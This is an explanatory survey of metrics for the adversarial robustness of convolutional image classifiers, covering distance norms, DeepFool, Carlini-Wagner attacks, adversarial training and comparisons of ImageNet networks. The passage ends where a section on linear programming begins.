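# Measuring the adversarial robustness of deep convolutional image classifiers

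## What a robustness metric measures and why network and image size matter

An adversarial robustness metric is a number that measures how easily small, deliberately chosen changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label, such as "seven", "frog" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Since about 2012, the usual kind of image classifier has been the convolutional neural network.

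A deep convolutional network stacks many layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the image, and each filter outputs a weighted sum of the patch beneath it. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero, and the next layer runs its own filters over the result. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the top class's logit minus a rival's. If "wolf" leads "husky" by 0.5 and "teapot" by 9, any change that reduces the lead over "husky" by slightly more than 0.5 is enough to cause an error. Margins are measured in units of score, but an attacker changes pixels, so a large margin protects an image only if the scores don't change too steeply as the pixels change.

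A very small change to an image can sharply change a classifier's output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could produce a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

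An attacker who knows the network can find such changes with little computation by using the input gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can compute this one too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the training loss. A shift the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier of the time, gave their example picture.

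### Distance to the nearest error

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixel values that differ, ℓ1 adds up the absolute differences, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ∞ is the largest single difference. Two changes can be similar in size under one norm and very different under another. In a thumbnail with 3,072 pixel values, changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 1 in ℓ0 and 0.5 in each of the other norms. Changing all the values by 0.01 gives 3,072 in ℓ0, 30.7 in ℓ1, 0.55 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. The two changes are about equal in ℓ2, but the first is fifty times as large in ℓ∞ and the second is much larger in ℓ0 and ℓ1, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm.

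The quantity behind most metrics is the minimal distortion, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on a given image. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it is the solution of

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here x is an image with d pixel values, y is its correct label, δ is the change, p picks the norm and f_c is the logit of class c. The last condition keeps the altered image a legal image. (Definitions differ on one point that matters for averages. Under this one, an image that the model already gets wrong has a minimal distortion of zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ask instead for a change in the model's own prediction, so the same image gets a positive distance.)

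No formula gives the smallest change that flips an image's label, and a search may miss it. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and looked for the weight at which the label flipped. If the loss were convex, so that any local minimum was also the global one, this would give the exact minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the method finds an adversarial example but can't guarantee that it is the nearest one.

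Later attacks also give only an upper bound on the minimal distortion. If an attack finds an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 1.2, the minimal distortion is at most 1.2, but a closer example may exist even if the attack doesn't find one. A lower bound requires a proof, known as a certificate, that no change up to some size (say 0.3) alters the prediction. Together, the two results place the minimal distortion between 0.3 and 1.2. Weng and colleagues note that any successful attack supplies an upper bound, while a lower bound is hard to find.

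A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and a loose proof makes it look less robust. Attack-free scores estimate robustness without searching for adversarial examples. These estimates can be too high or too low, so someone has to check them against attacks or proofs before relying on them.

Instead of measuring a distance for every image, researchers can fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. Robust accuracy is then the share of test images whose minimal distortion exceeds ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a widely used public ranking of robust models, that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. (NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method avoids a running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.) In practice, researchers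 run attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is again an upper bound, here on the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose it over certificates because certified figures often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models trained without certification.

The bound is only as good as the attack, and some models make attacks fail without being any safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "gradient masking" for a model that "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples. Such a model's errors may still lie as close to the image as before.

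Adversarial training does move the errors further away, at least for the kind of change it targets. It trains the network on adversarial examples made during training; a standard model is one trained without them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem in two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

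The inner part looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed images. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and their classifier for small colour photos kept 45.8% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has since listed a model for those photos that reaches 75.28% at the same budget under a stronger set of attacks, the highest robustness in its list. Adversarially trained models also help check metrics. If strong attacks find errors much sooner in a standard model than in its adversarially trained counterpart, but a metric ranks the standard model as more robust, the metric is probably at fault.

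### Three datasets and one conversion

Most of the evidence about these metrics comes from three collections of images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. ImageNet is the large photo collection used in the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its photos vary in size, so each classifier first crops or rescales them, often to 224 × 224 pixels, as with the robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

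| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, three colours | 224 × 224, three colours |
| Input values (d) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Typical networks | two convolutional layers and one dense layer | ResNet, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-70-16 | AlexNet, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, ConvNeXt-L |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget (ε) | 0.3 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |
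| Longest ℓ2 change within it | 8.4 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

The number in a name like ResNet-152 is the number of layers. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width. Some recent ImageNet models, such as Swin-L, are transformers rather than convolutional networks, but they also take pixels as input and output logits.

Budgets differ between datasets because a change within the budget usually should not alter the correct label, and some images can be changed more than others before that happens. MNIST allows a large budget because its digits are almost pure black and white and, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, people can still read them after fairly large changes. The budget must stay below 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by that much can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can handle. A budget of 0.3 is more than half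 of that limit.

The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. If no pixel value moves by more than ε, then each of the d squared differences is at most ε², their sum is at most dε², and the ℓ2 length is at most

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

A change reaches this length, ε√d, when every pixel value moves by the full ε. If ε is at most 0.5, every pixel value can move that far in at least one direction. For MNIST, √d is 28 and ε is 0.3, so the length is 8.4. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, √d is about 55.4 and 388, and their smaller budgets give lengths of 1.7 and 6.1.

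The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half the one on CIFAR-10, but it allows an ℓ2 change three and a half times as long. A minimal ℓ2 distortion of 2 is longer than any change the usual budget allows on CIFAR-10, but only about a third of the maximum on ImageNet. Readers therefore learn little about either network from seeing a distortion of 2 for both, and can't conclude that the two are equally robust.

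This problem arises in the first paper on the subject, in which Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root-mean-square difference per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of d. The distortion was 0.058 for a small MNIST network and about 0.0065 for AlexNet, so AlexNet looks nine times more fragile. Multiplying by the square root of d (taking AlexNet's input as 224 × 224 in three colours) gives ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 and 2.5, so AlexNet looks more robust. Both calculations are correct, but neither settles which network is more robust, because the images and the tasks differ as well.

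The same problem arises within a single dataset. Enlarging a photo and its adversarial change so that each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doesn't alter how the picture looks or the ℓ∞ size of the change, but it doubles the change's ℓ2 length. Croce and colleagues let ImageNet models use the input resolution their designers chose, but apply the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 to all of them. Within that limit, the longest ℓ2 change is 10.4 for a model that takes 384 × 384 inputs, compared with 6.1 for one that takes 224 × 224 inputs.

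The same ranking includes a separate CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This budget allows a single pixel value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the change allowed by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it forbids most changes that shift every value a little. Each budget permits some changes that the other forbids, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

The number of input values may affect how vulnerable the network is, as well as how the metric measures it. Goodfellow and colleagues analyzed the simplest case, a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n becomes, but the shift grows in proportion to n, so many invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Going from 784 inputs to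 150,528 would multiply the shift by 192 if the average weight magnitude stayed the same. It may not stay the same in trained networks, and deep networks aren't linear, so this figure doesn't predict the effect on any real model.

### From digits to photographs

A metric that works on a two-layer digit classifier may not work on a 152-layer network with a thousand classes, and for years few people checked. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues objected in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2018) that most proposed metrics had been tested only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, or on very few models. They had a reason to find fault with other metrics because they were introducing their own, but their description was fair for much of the early work.

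*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a related objection, arguing that results on low-resolution images like CIFAR-10 do not carry over well to larger ones. Its evidence concerns how easily a detector can spot the altered images. This also changes with resolution, but it is a different property from how far errors lie from the original image.

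The preference for small images has persisted despite both complaints. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel took from the public ranking in 2026, 156 were for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 30 were for ImageNet.

We still need to determine which of the proposed metrics measure robustness on deep ImageNet classifiers, and which only appeared to because they were tested on small networks and images. Moving from those tests to ImageNet increases the number of input values, the depth of the network, the number of classes and the computation the metric requires for each image.

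## Average distance to an error, from DeepFool to comparisons of ImageNet networks

The most direct way to score a whole network is to estimate the minimal distortion for each test image and average the results. In 2015 this took too long on large networks. Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method took seconds per image even on small networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step gradient method was fast but changed images much more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced *DeepFool*, an attack that took less than a second per image on ImageNet networks and, they argued, came close to the true minimum. It treats the network as linear, solves that easier problem exactly, and repeats from the resulting image until the label changes.

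### From a linear classifier to a deep network

Take a classifier with two classes and one score, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary. The shortest route from an image x₀ to this boundary meets it at a right angle, and moving along that route changes the score by ‖w‖₂ per unit of distance. The minimal ℓ2 distortion is therefore

$$\frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

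Here the score corresponds to the margin and w to the input gradient, so the distance is the margin divided by the length of the gradient. A margin of 1.2 and a gradient of length 4 give a distance of 0.3. Multiplying all the weights by ten would give a margin of 12, a gradient of length 40 and the same distance, so the ratio is a better guide than the margin alone.

With many classes there is one flat boundary for each rival. If c is the predicted class, the distance to the boundary with rival k is

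$$d_k=\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_k(x_0)}{\|\nabla f_c(x_0)-\nabla f_k(x_0)\|_2},$$

and the minimal distortion is the smallest of these distances. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up. Suppose "husky" trails "wolf" by 1.2 and the gradient of that margin has length 4, while "coyote" trails by 2 but its margin has a gradient of length 10. The boundary with "husky" is 0.3 away and the boundary with "coyote" only 0.2.

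The decision boundaries of a deep network are curved. DeepFool computes the logits and their gradients at the image, replaces each logit with its linear approximation, and moves the image to the nearest boundary of the approximated classifier. The real logits at the new point usually differ from the approximation, so DeepFool linearises again there and takes another step. If the first step had length 0.3 and left a margin of 0.3 with a gradient of length 3, the second step would have length 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. The attack stops when the label changes and returns the sum of its steps. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it multiplies this sum by 1.02 to push the image across. If both steps in the example pointed the same way, the result would have length 0.4 × 1.02, or about 0.41.

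The same method works for other norms with a different denominator. For ℓ∞, it divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker who may change every pixel value slightly gains from all the changes at once.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They acknowledged that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change, so a DeepFool distance is an upper bound on the minimal distortion.

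### A score for the whole test set

To get one number for a network, they divided the length of each change by the length of the image and averaged over the test set D:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Here r̂(x) is the change DeepFool finds. A score of 0.01 means that, on average, a change with one hundredth of the image's norm is enough to alter the label. Higher scores mean more robust networks.

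| Network (dataset) | Test error | DeepFool score | DeepFool time per image | Score by the method of Szegedy and colleagues | Score by the one-step gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 s | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.05 s | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 | 1.1 s | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 |
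| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.22 s | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.51 s | none | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.80 s | none | 0.047 |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop without one. On the four small networks, DeepFool matched or beat the older optimisation method in a small fraction of the time. Its lead over the one-step method looks larger than it should, because the team ran that method with a single step size per network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, and most images would have needed a smaller step.

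The two ImageNet scores are about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 scores, but much of that drop comes from dividing by the ℓ2 length of the image, which is larger in ImageNet. According to *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019), the average length, converted to pixel values from 0 to 1, is about 29 in CIFAR-10 and 197 in ImageNet. Multiplying the scores by these lengths gives distances of 0.67 for Network in Network and 0.37 for GoogLeNet, which are rough because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages. GoogLeNet looks twelve times as fragile by the relative score but less than twice as fragile by distance. The score is safer for comparing networks on the same images, though even then a dark image counts for more than a bright one that needs the same change.

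The less accurate network had the higher score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the more accurate one did on MNIST. Three pairs of networks are too few to show whether accuracy and robustness conflict. CaffeNet's average also includes the 42.6% of photos that it misclassified even without alteration, because any change of prediction counts.

### Eight networks and a perceptual score

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared the accuracy and robustness of eight ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, two versions of GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Their top-1 errors (the share of images on which the first guess is wrong) ranged from 43.2% for AlexNet to 25.1% for ResNet-152. They tested every network on the same 10,000 training images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, choosing only images that all eight networks classified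 correctly.

They used three attacks that need little computation. Each computes one direction and moves along it until the label changes. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The fast gradient value method uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. The "hot/cold" method picks a direction that lowers the score of the current class and raises the score of the closest competing class.

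Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the team reported the perceptual adversarial similarity score, or PASS. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, had designed it because norms match human vision badly. Shifting a photo by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, yet along a sharp edge the shift can produce the largest possible ℓ∞ difference. PASS first aligns the altered image x̃ with the original x, using a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, scale or tilt the picture. It then computes the structural similarity index (SSIM) of the aligned pair:

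$$\text{PASS}(\tilde x,x)=\text{SSIM}(\psi(\tilde x,x),\,x).$$

In this formula ψ is the alignment. For each small window of two images a and b, SSIM multiplies three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{ab}+C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_3}.$$

The μ terms are the windows' average brightnesses, the σ terms with one subscript are their standard deviations, and σ with two subscripts is their covariance. The C terms are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 for identical images. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) explains that the calculation uses greyscale versions of the images, so a colour change that leaves the grey level unchanged doesn't affect the score.

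The more accurate networks generally needed larger changes in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ before they made an error, and their adversarial images had lower PASS values. For example, on one photo of a tiger shark, the ℓ2 distance to an error under the fast gradient value attack was 0.06 for VGG-16, 0.24 for GoogLeNet, 0.44 for ResNet-50 and 0.65 for ResNet-152. PASS fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9985 across these networks. These values indicate that nobody would notice any of the changes, but PASS barely separates networks whose ℓ2 distances differ tenfold.

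Rozsa and colleagues concluded that better models are more robust, and suggested that accurate networks learn features that keep the classes further apart.

### Eighteen networks and a fitted law

Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a larger comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). They tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest of the MobileNets, which were built for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, which an automated search designed. They drew 1,000 random validation images and tested each network only on those it classified correctly.

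They used four attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method, and another an iterative version that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. A third, named C&W after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, searches for an image x′ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} f_i(x')-f_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes the logit of a chosen target class t above all the others, by a margin of κ if the attacker wants a confident error. λ balances the two terms. The last attack, EAD-L1, adds an ℓ1 penalty to the same formula. For each image, the team searched for the settings that gave the smallest successful change.

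The iterative and C&W attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt, so the networks had to be compared by distance instead of success rate. Requiring confident errors made the success rates differ more, but the differences were misleading. At κ = 40, the C&W attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although that network was among the easiest to fool as measured by distance. Networks differ in the range of their logits, so a logit lead of 40 is fairly easy to reach on some and nearly impossible on others.

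Plotting distance against accuracy, Su and colleagues fitted a straight line in the logarithm of the error rate. For the iterative attack it was

$$\ell_\infty\ \text{distance}=0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})+0.062.$$

The line gives an average distance of about 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.026 for VGG-16 and 0.011 for NASNet, and each halving of the error rate lowers the distance by 0.02. The C&W attack gave a similar line for ℓ2, as did CLEVER, a score computed without running an attack, on 100 of the images. The trend also held for the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so it didn't arise from testing different networks on different photos.

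The law is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it appears. The team fitted it to only six networks, those on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and harder to fool. Within any such group, the more accurate networks must have the shorter distances, so the fitted line was certain to slope downward. The other twelve networks fell short of the frontier, some of them badly. MobileNet-0.50-160 had an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's 56.9%, but it was one of the most vulnerable networks and AlexNet was the most robust, so low accuracy evidently isn't enough to make a network robust. The study does show that the most accurate networks of 2018 were easier to fool than AlexNet.

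The line also cannot continue indefinitely, because it reaches a distance of zero at an accuracy of about 88%. Bunzel lists a standard model from 2022 with 91.0% accuracy, for which the formula would give a negative distance.

The team also overcorrected the ℓ2 distances for the networks' different input sizes. They divided each distance by the number of pixels, but enlarging a photo raises the pixel count faster than the ℓ2 length. The same visible change therefore counts for about 25% less on a network with 299 × 299 inputs, such as Inception-v3, than on one with 224 × 224 inputs. The ℓ∞ results don't have this problem, and they show the same trend.

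Architecture affected robustness more than size did. Networks in the same family had similar distances regardless of their number of weights, though deeper networks in the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families had slightly larger ℓ∞ distances. AlexNet, with 60 million weights, was the most robust, although VGG-16 and VGG-19 have more than twice as many.

### Errors that carry over from one network to another

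Both studies also measured transfer, the share of adversarial examples made on one network that fool another. Transfer matters when attackers can't inspect the network they want to fool and must make their images on a different one.

Rozsa and colleagues found low transfer rates. Of the sign-method examples made on VGG-16, 29% fooled VGG-19, but only 12% of those made on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50, and examples made on AlexNet almost never fooled another network. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks and found transfer rates close to 100% within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families. Most examples transferred poorly to other families, but those made on VGG networks transferred well to almost all the other networks.

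The size of the changes probably explains most of this gap. Rozsa's team stopped at the first change that fooled the source network, while the near-100% rates come from an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, about 19 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Su's team confirmed that larger budgets transfer better, and that the one-step attack transfers better than C&W, which finds much smaller changes. Attacks that measure distance well therefore tend to transfer poorly.

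A transfer rate describes a pair of networks and an attack, so it can't replace the average distance to an error. A network with an unusual design may resist adversarial examples made for other networks while its own errors lie very close to the image. The two studies do agree that networks of the same family tend to share their errors.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two teams disagree less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest. In Su's ℓ∞ results, deeper ResNets are both more accurate and slightly more robust, which fits Rozsa's finding. The teams' results conflict on older networks such as AlexNet and VGG. Su's team found these harder to fool than the more accurate networks that followed, while Rozsa's team found them easier to fool.

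One difference is that Rozsa's attacks accepted any wrong label or aimed at the closest wrong class, whereas Su's law concerns a target class chosen at random. On ImageNet a random class is much further away. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.32 to get any wrong label from Inception-v3, 0.96 for a typical target and 2.22 for the least likely one. The two methods would rank a network differently if one wrong class were close and the other 998 were distant. Rozsa's team also used training images, which the networks had already learned to classify, while Su's used validation images.

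I think the difference in attack strength more likely explains the disagreement, and this counts against the earlier study. An attack that moves in a straight line along the first gradient misses the nearest error when the gradient changes direction quickly, so the measured distance is too long. A deep network can then look robust only because the attack failed to find closer errors. Su's attacks recompute the gradient at each step and so give tighter upper bounds on the distance. DeepFool's two ImageNet scores also come from an iterative attack, and they differ in the same direction as Su's.

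### How good the distances are

DeepFool corrects its direction at each step, but it still depends on the network being nearly linear around the image. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested this assumption in *SuperDeepFool*. The smallest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient there should be 1. For DeepFool, it was 0.89 on the small LeNet but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10, all trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so DeepFool reached ResNet-18's boundary by moving almost parallel to it. DeepFool also overshot the boundary, since most of its changes still fooled the network when shrunk by up to about a tenth.

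To fix this, they project the change back onto the gradient direction after each DeepFool run and repeat. The table compares DeepFool's ℓ2 distances with those from this attack and from C&W.

| Network | DeepFool | Stronger attack | DeepFool too long by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network (mean, C&W) | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 network (mean, C&W) | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (median, SuperDeepFool) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
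| Inception-v3, ImageNet (mean, C&W) | 0.91 | 0.32 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (median, SuperDeepFool) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet (median, SuperDeepFool) | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

DeepFool overestimates the distance to an error by a factor that varies from 1.6 to 5, so it can misrank networks. A difference between two DeepFool scores that is smaller than this variation may be measurement error, including the 1.4-fold difference between CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Larger differences are more reliable. DeepFool correctly ranks the adversarially trained ResNet-50 well ahead of the standard one, although it shows about a fourfold advantage and the stronger attack shows a ninefold one.

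The error is smaller on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 probably because such networks are closer to linear. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average curvature (relative to gradient length) of 74 for a standard network, and 4.3 and 1.7 for two adversarially trained ones. But DeepFool can still greatly overestimate the distance on a robust network. On a robust MNIST classifier, it gave a median distance of 5.31, while the best attack found 1.26.

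The number of classes is another source of error. The published DeepFool algorithm compares all the other classes at every step, which on ImageNet requires the gradients of 1,000 logits. Abdollahpoorrostam's team counted only 23 gradient computations per image for DeepFool on ResNet-50, which suggests that practical versions check only a few of the highest-scoring classes. Such a version misses the nearest boundary if it belongs to a lower-scoring class, like "coyote" in the example above.

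DeepFool can fail on networks that are not robust. Defensive distillation, a training method once promoted as a protection, made the logits of one network about 80 times larger. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then returned values so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool failed on such networks, while their own attack, which works on the logits, succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the average distance found by their attack on MNIST only from 1.36 to 1.7. This effect is called gradient masking, and an average over only the images on which DeepFool succeeds does not reveal it.

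A poor attack can also give a misleading measure of whether training has helped. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step adversarial examples, then measured its robustness with both the one-step method and DeepFool. The one-step method showed gains throughout, while DeepFool showed a much smaller gain, and a loss after the first round of training.

Averaging minimal distances loses information, even when the distances are exact. Suppose every image has a minimal distortion of 0.5 on one network, while on another half the images have 0.05 and half have 0.95. Both averages are 0.5, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 fools the second network on half the images and the first on none. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam's team found a mean of 0.81 and a median of 0.73, a sign that some images with large distances pull the mean up.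 Studies also often average over successful attacks only, which can lower the mean because attacks tend to fail on the hardest images. A median or a full robustness curve avoids some of these problems and requires no further attacks once the distances have been computed.

### What changes with adversarial training

Rozsa's and Su's teams tested only standard models, and the DeepFool table includes only standard models too. For a given architecture, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. Bunzel matched 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photos. The largest drop was 20.5 points, and only one robust model was more accurate than its standard counterpart, by 0.4 points.

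Among adversarially trained networks, though, the more accurate ones tend to be more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists 21 such ImageNet models with their accuracy on unaltered photos and their robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The correlation between the two is about 0.82. Part of this is automatic, since a photo that a network misclassifies before the attack can't count toward its robust accuracy. But the share of correctly classified photos that remain correctly classified under attack also rises, from 59% for ResNet-101 (71.0% accurate) to 78% for Swin-L (79.7% accurate). There are exceptions, such as a Swin-B model with a middling accuracy of 75.3% and the lowest robust accuracy of the 21, 38.8%.

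Models in such a list differ in size and training recipe as well as design. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of four architectures, all trained in the same way on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then the percentage robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget in the heading.

| Architecture | Standard model, tested at 0.25 | Trained and tested at 0.25 | Trained and tested at 3 |
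|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3 / 57.5 | 83.2 / 78.3 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 80.2 / 74.9 | 69.2 / 46.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 / 45.9 | 79.3 / 73.6 | 69.9 / 47.5 |
| VGG-16 | 82.5 / 41.4 | 80.0 / 74.6 | 66.5 / 45.8 |

Among the standard models, VGG-16 is the second most accurate and the least robust. After adversarial training at either budget, the models rank in the same order by accuracy and by robustness. Training with a budget of 0.25 lowers a model's accuracy little or not at all, while a budget of 3 lowers it by between 7 and 16 points. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes mainly from the size of the training budget, and a better architecture can improve both.

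More training data and computation can do so as well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 79 million weights that reached 93.11% accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy, beating the robustness record set by a network with 267 million weights. A larger network with more training reached 93.68% and 73.71%.

Su's law therefore doesn't hold for adversarially trained networks, and comparisons of standard models may reveal little about which architectures can become robust. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16 had similar distances to the decision boundary after standard training, but that the WideResNet had larger distances after adversarial training.

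## Adversarial frequency and severity computed by linear programming

The average distance to the nearest error includes images whose nearest error is so far away that the altered picture no longer resembles the original. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) proposed setting such images aside and describing the rest with two numbers: how many there are and how close their errors are. They also wanted to stop researchers from evaluating a network with the same attack used to train it.

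### Two statistics and a threshold

They start from the smallest distortion of an image x₀, in the ℓ∞ norm, that changes a classifier f's own prediction. They call this pointwise robustness and write it ρ(f, x₀).

Adversarial frequency φ is the share of images whose pointwise robustness is at most ε. Adversarial severity μ is the average pointwise robustness of those images alone:

$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr[\rho(f,x_0)\le\varepsilon],\qquad \mu(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}[\rho(f,x_0)\mid\rho(f,x_0)\le\varepsilon].$$

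Adversarial frequency is close to one minus robust accuracy, but not identical. An image that the network already misclassifies always lowers robust accuracy, but it adds to the frequency only if a small change to the image changes the network's prediction.

A smaller severity means closer errors and a worse network. But severity can fall even when a network improves. Suppose four images have distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.5, and ε is 0.08. The frequency is 50% and the severity is 0.02. If retraining moves the second image's nearest error from 0.03 to 0.1, the frequency falls to 25%, which is better, but the severity falls to 0.01, which looks worse although no image has become easier to attack. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important number and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

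### From a network to a linear program

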